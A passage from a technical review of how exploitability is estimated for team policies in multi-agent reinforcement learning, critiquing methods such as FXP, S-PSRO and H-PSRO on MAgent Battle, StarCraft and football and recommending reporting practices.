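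1. The main team continues training from where it left off. It plays against itself in 20% of games by default. In the rest, it plays against its own past versions and past counter-teams, facing those that beat it most often more frequently.
2. A new counter-team trains against past versions of the main team. It starts from scratch or from an early, partly trained version, so it is less likely to get stuck at the same local equilibrium. It mostly plays opponents near its own level.
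3. FXP saves a copy of each team for use in later rounds.

In team rock-paper-scissors, a counter-team can learn to play rock and beat a main team that always plays scissors. The main team then has to respond, which moves it away from the local equilibrium. In the paper's experiment, FXP reached the global equilibrium quickly, while PSRO with equal weights on all past policies circled it and approached slowly. The paper's theorems cover self-play and learning against fixed opponents, so the evidence for FXP itself is experimental.

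Xu and colleagues then compared seven methods in 3-vs-3 MAgent Battle. Each hit removes 2 of an agent's 10 health points. A team earns a reward of 0.1 for each hit and 10 for each kill, and loses the same amounts when its own agents are hit or killed. The researchers estimated exploitability by training a new team against each method's final policy or population, and averaged the results over three runs.

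| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Neural replicator dynamics, a form of self-play | 26.72 | 1143 |
| PSRO, equal mixture | 24.63 | 1495 |
| PSRO, Nash mixture | 22.54 | 1544 |
| Online double oracle, a PSRO variant | 21.76 | 1589 |
| Fictitious self-play, against past versions | 21.21 | 1627 |
| FXP | 10.62 | 1832 |

These exploitability figures sum over both teams, so averaging would halve them. The two measures rank all seven methods in the same order, unlike in several earlier examples. Self-play produced the defensive team described earlier. The PSRO teams attacked in ways that suited particular past opponents, while FXP's team waited for a chance to attack together.

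FXP's advantage is large, but all of these estimates are lower bounds on exploitability. An exploiting team also has to learn joint moves, and can get stuck for the same reasons as the teams it is testing. FXP may therefore score better partly because its policy is harder to learn to beat, even if a perfect opponent could win more from it than the estimate suggests.

### Testing only some deviations

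Someone who already knows a game's equilibrium can test a policy against a short list of deviations. Xu and colleagues did this in a game where players seek rewards, attack or defend. Two attackers take all of the other team's rewards unless one of its members defends. The global equilibrium mixes three team plans: everyone seeks the best reward, two players attack while the rest seek it, or one defends while the rest seek it. They measured exploitability by adding up the gains from switching to each plan. FXP and PSRO with a Nash mixture reached zero exploitability by this measure, but none of the self-play methods did.

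Liu and colleagues propose a general version of this idea for large two-team games. They choose a deviation set, which lists the policies that the players may switch to. A policy is a restricted equilibrium if no switch in the set increases either team's reward. The restricted equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the set contains only changes by one player at a time, and a TMECor, which they call a CTME, if the set contains every joint change. More policies qualify when the set is smaller.

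In team rock-paper-scissors, which policies pass depends on the set chosen. The table shows the most a team can gain by deviating when both teams always play the same move.

| Both teams play | One player switches | Teammates switch to the same action | Any joint switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rock passes if teammates can switch only to matching actions, and scissors passes if only one player can switch. Both lose every game to a team that can make any joint switch. Liu and colleagues measure a team's cooperative ability by the number of joint policies its members can switch to together, and argue that equilibria with a higher count resist exploitation better. The table shows that a count is not enough, because a single-player change beats rock without any cooperation.

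### The sample factor

The number of joint deviations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Liu and colleagues propose to limit the number of tests with a sample factor f, which sets how many to add for each new teammate:

number of tests = initial number + f × number of added teammates

For example, 10¹⁰ tests cover every joint action of a team of ten players with ten actions each. If the team grows to 100 players and the factor for team size is 100, the number of tests rises by 90 × 100, to 10¹⁰ + 9,000. The number of joint actions rises to 10¹⁰⁰ (Liu and colleagues misprint this as 10²⁰), so the tests cover only about one in 10⁹⁰. A second factor also increases the number of tests when players have more policies to choose from.

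A policy that passes is safe against opponents who can switch only to the policies on the list. The sample factor sets the length of this list but not its contents, so the list could omit a deviation that wins every game. Choosing the deviations at random would give only a weak guarantee. If 10¹⁰ random joint actions all fail to gain, a researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10¹⁰ of all joint actions would succeed. With 10¹⁰⁰ joint actions, about 3 × 10⁹⁰ could still succeed, and an opponent who searches for them could find one more often than random sampling would.

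Liu and colleagues point out that opponents can't search every joint policy either, which is a reasonable argument for accepting a weaker guarantee in practice. But an opponent needs to find only one deviation that works, and the Go exploiters found theirs after searching only a tiny fraction of the possible policies.

### S-PSRO and learning in turn

Liu and colleagues developed Sequential PSRO (S-PSRO) to approximate a restricted equilibrium in large games. It uses the PSRO loop, but each teammate has a separate policy, and the teammates update their policies one after another, each taking account of what the earlier ones chose. They share this information only during training and do not need to communicate in a match.

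The method relies on a formula for dividing credit among teammates. The advantage of an action is how much more the team can expect to earn by taking it now than by following its current policy. For a team of n players,

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₂ | a₁) + … + Aₙ(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the extra gain from one player's action, given the actions of the players before them. The formula always holds because each term is the difference between two successive expected payoffs, so the intermediate payoffs cancel. If every player chooses an action with a positive term, the joint action must improve on the current policy. The theory behind S-PSRO uses this to guarantee that the team's reward never falls between rounds of updates.

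Steady improvement can still stop well short of a team best response. Suppose both teams always play scissors in team rock-paper-scissors, and the learning team considers switching to rock. The first player's switch changes the team's move to paper, which lowers its payoff by 1 (A₁ = −1). The second player's switch then changes paper to rock, which raises the payoff by 2 (A₂ = 2). Together, the switches would gain 1, and the team would win every game. But the first player doesn't switch because A₁ is negative, so the second player can't make the change from paper to rock.

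Starting from random policies solves this problem in team rock-paper-scissors, but not in Xu and colleagues' game with larger teams. In the earlier example with ten players per team, suppose all the opponents always choose 1. A player gains by choosing 0 more often only if all nine teammates already choose 0 together more than one time in 12. Random teammates do so far less often, so each player in turn moves towards 1, and the team ties instead of winning 2.

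S-PSRO's pseudocode doesn't contain the sample factor. The outer loop solves the small game and adds a new team to the population. The inner loop plays games and updates the teammates in turn until training converges or reaches its iteration limit. Neither loop keeps a list of deviations or counts how many it has tested. Liu and colleagues say only that the sample factor increases with the maximum number of training iterations, and they report no value for it in their experiments. S-PSRO may still find good policies, but the linear growth in tests is a theoretical property of the restricted equilibrium, and no result shows that the algorithm performs those tests.

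### Does one shared network make teammates act alike?

Liu and colleagues argue that Team-PSRO is limited by parameter sharing, which means training all teammates with one neural network. They say that every player follows the policy of a single "pivot", so the team can learn only synchronised behaviour. Opponents who can coordinate in other ways could then easily exploit the team's policies.

But a shared network still receives a different observation from each player, so it can select a pass for the footballer with the ball and a forward run for the one near the goal. In the earlier example, three teammates each see one of three private observations and choose between two actions. They have 512 pure joint policies with separate networks and 2³ = 8 with a shared network, but most of those eight can make teammates act differently when their observations differ. If each observation also includes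 the player's number, the network has nine possible inputs, and the team again has all 2⁹ = 512 joint policies.

Teammates that share parameters can still achieve the best possible guarantee in some games, even when they see exactly the same thing. In team rock-paper-scissors, they can sample their actions independently from a shared policy. A team could use two such policies, one choosing 0 with probability 0.789 and the other with probability 0.211, and flip a coin before each game to choose between them. It would then play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, which is the TMECor. A PSRO population can contain both policies, so it can represent this mixture.

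Parameter sharing is also optional. McAleer and colleagues used it because it helps stabilise training, and they note that other cooperative learning algorithms could replace MAPPO. The criticism is strongest when teammates have different roles but the network's input doesn't indicate which player it is controlling.

### Teams with different roles

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, examine that case with another version of team rock-paper-scissors. The team plays scissors whenever the first player chooses b, rock if both choose a, and paper if only the second chooses b. Suppose a shared policy chooses a with probability x for both players. Against opponents who always play rock, it earns

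x(1 − x) − (1 − x) = −(1 − x)²

This is never positive, so a team that starts with rock can't learn a winning reply. Team-PSRO stayed near rock in the experiment, although a team with separate policies could beat it every time by playing paper.

Liu and colleagues' solution, Heterogeneous-PSRO (H-PSRO), gives each teammate a separate network and updates the networks in turn, much as S-PSRO does. They correctly show that a mixture of such teams can represent any shared random plan. They also claim to prove that H-PSRO is never more exploitable than Team-PSRO, but the proof assumes that the sequential updates find the best joint policy available. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that this kind of training improves steadily and reaches a Nash equilibrium when the opponents are fixed. As in the examples above, such an equilibrium can be far from a team best response.

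The paper's general claim, that sharing a network always excludes some joint policies, is weaker than its example. The proof gives all teammates the same action probabilities whatever they observe, but in the paper's formula for MAPPO, each player's action depends on that player's observation.

Separate networks helped considerably. In a small game designed to require different roles, H-PSRO reduced exploitability to below 10⁻⁶, while Team-PSRO stopped at about 2.95. Liu and colleagues also tested both methods on three StarCraft maps with mixed types of units. Against teams trained with HAPPO, which also uses separate networks and sequential updates, H-PSRO won between 56% and 85% of its games and Team-PSRO won between 1% and 10%. Part of this advantage may arise because H-PSRO trains its own teams in almost the same way as HAPPO. Both methods won at least 95% of their games against teams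 trained with MAPPO.

The StarCraft results also raise doubts about the exploitability estimates. Liu and colleagues report that H-PSRO's exploitability was approximately zero on all three maps. Because the two sides have identical units, a policy with zero exploitability should at least break even against any opponent. Yet on the smallest map, H-PSRO won only 34% of its games against a team trained by a third method, the Multi-Agent Transformer. Unless most of the other games were draws, or the reward used to estimate exploitability differs greatly from winning, the estimate for that map was too low.

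The paper also reports results for MAgent Battle, but its figures for H-PSRO are the same as those Liu and colleagues published earlier for S-PSRO, so they are not new evidence. It leaves out the 3-vs-3 games, in which S-PSRO had done worse than ordinary PSRO.

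## What estimates show when opponents differ in exploitation ability

An exploiter team rarely wins as much as a team best response would, and the shortfall can vary widely between exploiters. Liu and colleagues tested the same team policies against five kinds of opponent team. Against one policy, the most successful opponents came out well ahead, while the least successful did worse than players who acted at random.

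### Expression and search

Exploiters miss gains for two reasons. Let π be the fixed policy of the team being tested, b a true team best response to it, and D the set of joint policies that an exploiter team can express. If the search through D ends at the policy e, the exploiter misses

u(b, π) − u(e, π) = [u(b, π) − max over d in D of u(d, π)] + [max over d in D of u(d, π) − u(e, π)]

where u is the exploiting team's payoff. The first bracket is the gain that only policies outside D can achieve. The second is the gain that some policy in D achieves but the search didn't find.

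A small game from Liu and colleagues' paper shows how either can hide a weakness. Two teams of two players each choose 0 or 1. If all four choose 0, the first team gets 1. If the opponents stay at 0, the first team's payoff changes as follows:

- −1 if only its first player switches to 1
- 0 if only its second player switches
- 2 if both switch

The first team can therefore gain 1, but only by changing both policies. An exploiter that retrains only one player finds no gain because it cannot change both. An exploiter that retrains both players one at a time, starting from 0, also finds no gain, because changing either player's policy first makes the team worse off.

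Both exploiters give an estimate of zero, but the first needs a larger set of policies and the second needs a different starting point. If both players start by flipping coins, the second player gains by choosing 1 more often. The first player then gains by doing the same, and they reach the winning change.

A smaller set of options can also make the search easier, so a restricted exploiter can win more than an unrestricted one. If the two players must always match, for example, they have only two deterministic options and can try both.

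### Five kinds of opponent team

Liu and colleagues ran their test in MAgent Battle, the combat game on a grid, with 3, 6, 12 and 16 players per team. Each player has 21 possible actions. They trained policies with S-PSRO, with Team-PSRO and with a version of PSRO that uses one joint policy for the whole team. Each final policy then faced five kinds of opponent:

- **Sequential:** each player has a separate policy, and the players update in turn, taking account of earlier updates. S-PSRO trains its own teams this way.
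- **Joint:** a single policy chooses the whole team's action, as in the PSRO baseline.
- **Synchronised:** all the players share one network, as in Team-PSRO.
- **Uncorrelated:** each player has a separate policy, and they all update at once without coordinating.
- **Random:** the players choose actions at random and learn nothing.

In theory, the joint exploiter can express everything that the others can. The sequential exploiter can express any combination of individual policies, including those where the players all use the same one.

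The uncorrelated exploiter trains 16 separate policies at once and can change all of them, so it can reach any combination that the sequential exploiter can. The two differ in how they search. Liu and colleagues associate the uncorrelated exploiter with Nash equilibrium, but Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing policy alone. Testing such individual deviations would require retraining one player while the other 15 keep using the tested policy.

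The scores below are averages over three training runs. A higher score means that the opponents won more.

| Players per team | Tested policy | Sequential | Joint | Synchronised | Uncorrelated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | S-PSRO | 9.520 | 3.089 | 6.575 | 3.405 | −0.627 |
| 3 | Team-PSRO | 7.251 | 2.848 | 5.743 | 3.117 | −0.627 |
| 3 | PSRO | 2.428 | 2.122 | 0.625 | 1.888 | −0.732 |
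| 6 | S-PSRO | 20.223 | 11.074 | 11.153 | 7.010 | −4.640 |
| 6 | Team-PSRO | 23.877 | 18.390 | 13.581 | 14.842 | −2.980 |
| 6 | PSRO | 13.439 | 6.691 | 3.263 | 6.302 | −5.377 |
| 12 | S-PSRO | 12.964 | −1.172 | −2.062 | 0.403 | −7.749 |
| 12 | Team-PSRO | 28.182 | 4.931 | 6.676 | 16.060 | −4.650 |
| 12 | PSRO | 16.222 | 2.488 | 2.138 | 7.418 | −4.992 |
| 16 | S-PSRO | 13.449 | −1.711 | −10.198 | −0.563 | −6.854 |
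| 16 | Team-PSRO | 25.412 | −1.454 | −7.941 | 16.767 | −3.394 |
| 16 | PSRO | 26.929 | 0.597 | 6.396 | 22.239 | −2.656 |

The original paper calls these scores exploitability. Liu and colleagues reprint the results for 6, 12 and 16 players in their later paper on teams with different roles, where they define the score as twice one side's reward. The score is therefore a sum over both teams, like NashConv, and the averaged exploitability is half as large. The later paper also identifies the figures in brackets beside the scores as win rates.

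### What the scores reveal about the exploiters

With 16 players per team, the estimated exploitability of S-PSRO's policy was 13.449 using the sequential exploiter, −1.711 using the joint one and −10.198 using the synchronised one. Each estimate is a lower bound, so the policy's exploitability is at least 13.449, even though the other two exploiters failed to find that weakness. A researcher who ran only the synchronised test might wrongly conclude that the policy beats even opponents trained to exploit it.

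If the joint exploiter can express every joint policy, a perfect search would have scored at least 13.449, so its actual search fell short by at least 15.160. But a network with one output for each joint action would need 1.43 × 10²¹ outputs, so the exploiter must represent joint actions more compactly, and the paper doesn't explain how. This representation may leave out some joint policies, which could account for some of the shortfall.

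This explanation is much less plausible with three players per team, where there are only 9,261 joint actions. The joint exploiter still scored only 3.089 against S-PSRO's policy, while the sequential one scored 9.520. The joint exploiter therefore found at most 32% of the available gain, most likely because its search failed. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that the joint policy doesn't learn the more complex forms of cooperation.

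Negative scores also reveal weak exploiters. Each tested policy is a mixture of policies, and the two sides in MAgent Battle are symmetric, so a mixture played against itself earns 0 on average. At least one policy in the mixture must therefore earn 0 or more against the whole mixture. Researchers can find it without any training by playing each member against the mixture. Seven of the 48 scores for trained exploiters are negative, and using the policy found this way as the exploiter would have raised all seven to at least 0.

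Despite its training, the synchronised exploiter scored lower than random players against two of the 16-player policies. Against S-PSRO's policy, it scored −10.198 and random players scored −6.854, although it won 9% of its games and they won only 1%. Its score may be lower because the trained team attacks and loses more of its members, while random players often stay out of fights.

Liu and colleagues treat joint opponents as the strongest exploiters and uncorrelated opponents as the weakest. In the experiment, however, uncorrelated exploiters outscored joint ones against 8 of the 12 policies. The exploiters' order also depended on the policy they faced. With three players per team, the synchronised exploiter was the second most successful against S-PSRO's policy but the least successful of the trained exploiters against PSRO's.

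### A stable ranking with unstable margins

At a given team size, the three methods ranked in the same order against every opponent, except that S-PSRO and Team-PSRO tied against random players with three players per team. The order changed with team size. PSRO had the lowest scores in teams of 3 and 6, and S-PSRO had the lowest in teams of 12 and 16.

The margins between methods varied far more than their ranking. With 16 players, Team-PSRO's score was 0.257 higher than S-PSRO's against the joint exploiter but 17.330 higher against the uncorrelated one. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between training runs, so the smaller margin could be noise.

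The ranking was the same across opponents, including random players, which don't try to exploit anything. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how well the policies play in general instead of how much a best response could win from them. The trained exploiters could also miss the same weaknesses, which would make their agreement weaker evidence for the ranking.

The sequential exploiter had the highest score against each of the 12 policies, so its column gives the best lower bounds. With 16 players, it scored about half as much against S-PSRO's policy as against the other two. It won 43% of games against S-PSRO, 60% against Team-PSRO and 80% against PSRO. It could learn to beat the other two policies at this size, so its lower score against S-PSRO's policy is probably because that policy was harder for it to learn to beat.

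However, none of the policies was close to unexploitable. S-PSRO is meant to approximate an equilibrium at which sequentially coordinated opponents can't gain by changing policy. In a symmetric game, the sequential exploiter would score at most 0 against such an equilibrium, but it scored at least 9.520 against S-PSRO at every size. The later paper claims that PSRO does well with six players because it can find a TMECor there by enumerating attacking strategies. But the sequential exploiter scored 13.439 against PSRO's six-player policy and won 56% of its games, so PSRO had not found a TMECor.

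### Why lower bounds cannot rank policies

A policy with a lower estimate may be more exploitable than one with a higher estimate. Suppose exact calculation gives these losses for two policies:

| Policy | Most it can lose if one opponent deviates | Most it can lose if the whole team deviates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 6 |

An exploiter that changes one player at a time wins 2 from policy A and nothing from policy B, so B looks more robust. A full team best response wins 3 from A and 6 from B, so A is more robust against a coordinated team. Both of the weaker exploiter's results are correct lower bounds on exploitability, but they rank the policies in the wrong order.

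A comparison is safe if the exploiter found enough of the gain available against the policy with the lower score. Suppose it wins r_A from A and a larger amount r_B from B, and that r_A is a share c of what a best response would win from A. Then A's true loss is r_A/c and B's is at least r_B, so A is certainly less exploitable if

c > r_A / r_B

For the 16-player policies, S-PSRO's lead over PSRO holds if the sequential exploiter found more than 50% of the gain available against S-PSRO's policy, since 13.449/26.929 is about 0.50. The threshold for its lead over Team-PSRO is 53%. With 12 players, the threshold for its lead over PSRO rises to 80%, so that result is less secure.

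Nobody knows what share of the possible gain the exploiter found. The joint exploiter found at most 32% in the three-player case, so large shortfalls occur in this experiment. In Naboulsi's auction tests, trained exploiters also missed a larger share of the gain against less exploitable policies. This is a problem because the comparison depends on the share found against the policy that appears more robust.

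### Blind sampling and guided search

To see why exploiters can miss so much, suppose that exactly one joint action would exploit the tested team in some situation. A billion random draws would almost certainly find it in a small game but not in a large one:

| Players per team | Joint actions | Chance of finding the profitable one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,261 | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 8.58 × 10⁷ | 99.999% |
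| 12 | 7.36 × 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 7 million |
| 16 | 1.43 × 10²¹ | About 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Even at a billion draws per second, reaching a 50% chance with 16 players would take about 31,000 years. An exploit may also require the right joint actions over many steps, which would make it even harder to find by chance.

Learning algorithms can do much better because they also learn from attempts that only partly succeed. If each player's action contributes separately to the team's reward, the players can find their best actions one at a time, which takes only 336 tests for 16 players with 21 actions each.

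The difficulty depends on how many players must change together before the team gains anything. If two are enough, there are 120 possible pairs and 441 joint actions for each pair, or 52,920 combinations. For four players, there are about 354 million. A billion tests could cover every change by up to four players in one situation, but groups of five would need about 18 billion more.

The version of MAgent Battle that Xu and colleagues describe rewards hits as well as kills, so players can learn to hit opponents before they learn to kill them, and then learn that attacking the same opponent together kills it faster.

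Guided search does badly when partial attempts are punished, as when one player advances alone against a defensive team. The learner then becomes less likely to take the first step of an attack that would succeed if the whole team joined in. It may stop trying the full attack altogether, whereas random sampling still has some chance of trying it. Keeping the opponent fixed helps somewhat. In a simple game that Xu and colleagues analysed, learning against a fixed opponent succeeds from more starting policies than self-play does.

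### Testing with the exploiter used in training

PSRO methods repeatedly add policies that respond to the exploiters they train, so their final mixture should do well against exploiters of that kind. A test with the same kind of exploiter will probably not reveal weaknesses that training failed to find.

With 16 players, testing each method only with the kind of exploiter that matches its training would have been misleading, because both methods would have looked almost unexploitable. Team-PSRO trains with synchronised best responses, and its policy's score was −7.941 against the synchronised exploiter but 25.412 against the sequential one. PSRO trains with joint best responses, and its policy's score was 0.597 against the joint exploiter but 26.929 against the sequential one.

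S-PSRO may also have benefited from familiarity with the sequential exploiter. But with 12 and 16 players, its policies had the lowest scores even against the synchronised and joint exploiters, which the other two methods train with, so familiarity can't explain its whole lead. The uncorrelated exploiter isn't quite neutral either, since it uses a separate policy for each player, as S-PSRO does.

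The StarCraft results described earlier show a similar pattern. Team-PSRO nearly always beat teams trained with MAPPO, the algorithm it uses itself, but it rarely beat HAPPO teams and won at most 20% of its games against teams trained with the Multi-Agent Transformer. The MAPPO teams may have been weak, since H-PSRO also beat them almost every time, but a researcher who tested Team-PSRO only against them would have missed its poor results against the other teams.

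Policies that other methods produce can also be useful exploiters. *JaxAHT* (2026) found something similar in ad hoc teamwork, where agents must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It used PPO to train a best response to each partner, but agents trained with many different partners sometimes did better. The paper suggests that learning from scratch with a single partner may be hard, and that starting from a capable pretrained agent could improve the best-response estimate. In a competitive game, researchers could likewise start an exploiter from a rival method's policy.

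### What football results can replace

Neither of Liu and colleagues' papers reports exploitability estimates for its football experiments. In the first, S-PSRO's teams played five-a-side matches of 3,000 steps with a goalkeeper controlled by the game. The paper reports Elo ratings, goal difference against the built-in opponents, and relative population performance, which compares the best mixtures of two populations. On all three measures, S-PSRO did better than Team-PSRO and a version of PSRO with independently trained players.

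These measures answer useful questions about how well a team plays, but none includes an opponent trained to beat the final policy.

Liu and colleagues also measured passes, tackles, movement and possession. S-PSRO's players passed successfully in situations where Team-PSRO's failed. This is evidence of better coordination but not of robustness, because an opponent could learn to intercept predictable passes.

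Xu and colleagues trained FXP for the full 11-a-side game. It won over 94% of its games against the hardest built-in opponent and against Tikick, a program that learned partly by imitation, with an average lead of at least 2.7 goals. They warn that in football, as in rock-paper-scissors, good results against some opponents don't guarantee good results against others.

Both groups describe football as too complex for even an approximate estimate of exploitability. An accurate estimate may well be out of reach, but training a team against a fixed opponent gives a lower bound. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers did this with the built-in opponents. The trained teams won by an average of 12.83 goals on the easy setting, 5.54 on medium and 3.15 on hard, so the hard opponent can lose by at least 3.15 goals a game on average. The same procedure would have given a lower bound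 for FXP, although it might have needed much more training.

A very strong opponent can fail to expose a policy's weaknesses. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) tests learned policies for Connect4, a game with about 4 × 10¹² states. A program that solves the game was available as an opponent, but the researchers considered its results a poor guide to exploitability. The learned policy's weaknesses may be in positions missing from its training data, and a solver isn't designed to steer the game there. The researchers therefore built an opponent that first leads the policy into unfamiliar positions and then plays the winning moves.

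### Reporting estimates for teams

The best single estimate of a policy's exploitability is the highest score from several varied exploiters, measured again on new games so that luck doesn't inflate it. For teams, the exploiters should differ in how the players coordinate as well as in their learning algorithm and starting policies. The result is still a lower bound on exploitability, so *Mean-Field Diffuser*, the study of games with thousands of agents, uses the term "estimated exploitability".

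When researchers train a method several times, they should find the highest score any exploiter achieves against each policy before averaging across policies. Suppose one exploiter wins 4 from the first policy and 0 from the second, and another does the reverse. Both exploiters average 2, although each policy can lose at least 4. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), a study of team games with hidden information, computes the worst case in each of its 24 experimental blocks before averaging. Liu and colleagues' table gives only averages for each exploiter, so even its highest scores may understate how much the policies could lose.

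Researchers should also show how the exploiter's winnings changed during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers tested each exploiter over 1,000 rounds after every 5,000 training steps and averaged the latest ten tests. If winnings are still rising when training stops, the exploiter would probably have won much more with longer training. A flat curve is weaker evidence that no better strategy exists, because the exploiter may be stuck.

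*VGC-Bench* (2025), which tests agents for competitive Pokémon battles, measures exploitability as the highest win rate an exploiter reaches at any point in training. This avoids penalising an exploiter that gets worse later, as the synchronised one in MAgent Battle may have done. The paper also recommends repeated training runs when the exploiter does not win every game.

Exploitability estimates from different papers are hard to compare when the papers don't report how long the exploiters trained. Xu and colleagues estimated an exploitability of 22.54 for a PSRO method with MAPPO best responses in 3-vs-3 MAgent Battle. Liu and colleagues' highest estimate for Team-PSRO, a similar method, was 7.251 in a game of the same size. The game settings, reward scales or policies may have differed, or one group may have had better exploiters. Readers can't tell which, because Liu and colleagues don't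 report how long their exploiters trained.

Researchers can check exploiters on small team games with known solutions. TB-DAG can compute exact team best responses in small card games, and exact answers are easy to find in many matrix games. Liu and colleagues measured S-PSRO's exploitability in one such matrix game but didn't report how much of the available gain each of their five exploiters would find there.

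A check with small teams may not carry over to larger ones. In Xu and colleagues' game where players choose 0 or 1, the best response to a team that always chooses 1 is known for any team size. Everyone should choose 0, which wins an amount C. A player with N − 1 teammates learns to choose 0 only if all of them already do so together with probability above 1/(N + C). If C is 2 and everyone starts by flipping a coin, the comparison is as follows:

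| Players per team | Teammates all choose 0 | Probability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Finds the best response |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | Finds the best response |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/6 | Learns to choose 1 instead |

An exploiter whose players each adjust their own policy would pass this check with teams of three and fail with teams of four. Researchers who plan to test 16-player teams should therefore increase the team size in a solved game until their exploiter fails, and report the size at which it fails.

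Researchers should also state the deviation set, including how many opponents may change policy at once. In three-player games, for example, Solly's exploiter played alone against two copies of the program. That test doesn't measure how much two opponents could win by working together against one copy. For a 16-player team, researchers could retrain groups of one, two, four, eight and 16 opponents while the rest keep the tested policy. If the exploiters' winnings jump when the group grows from four to eight, exploiting the weakness probably requires more than four players to change policy together. If winnings fall as the group grows, the search has missed a better strategy, because a larger group can always do what a smaller one did.
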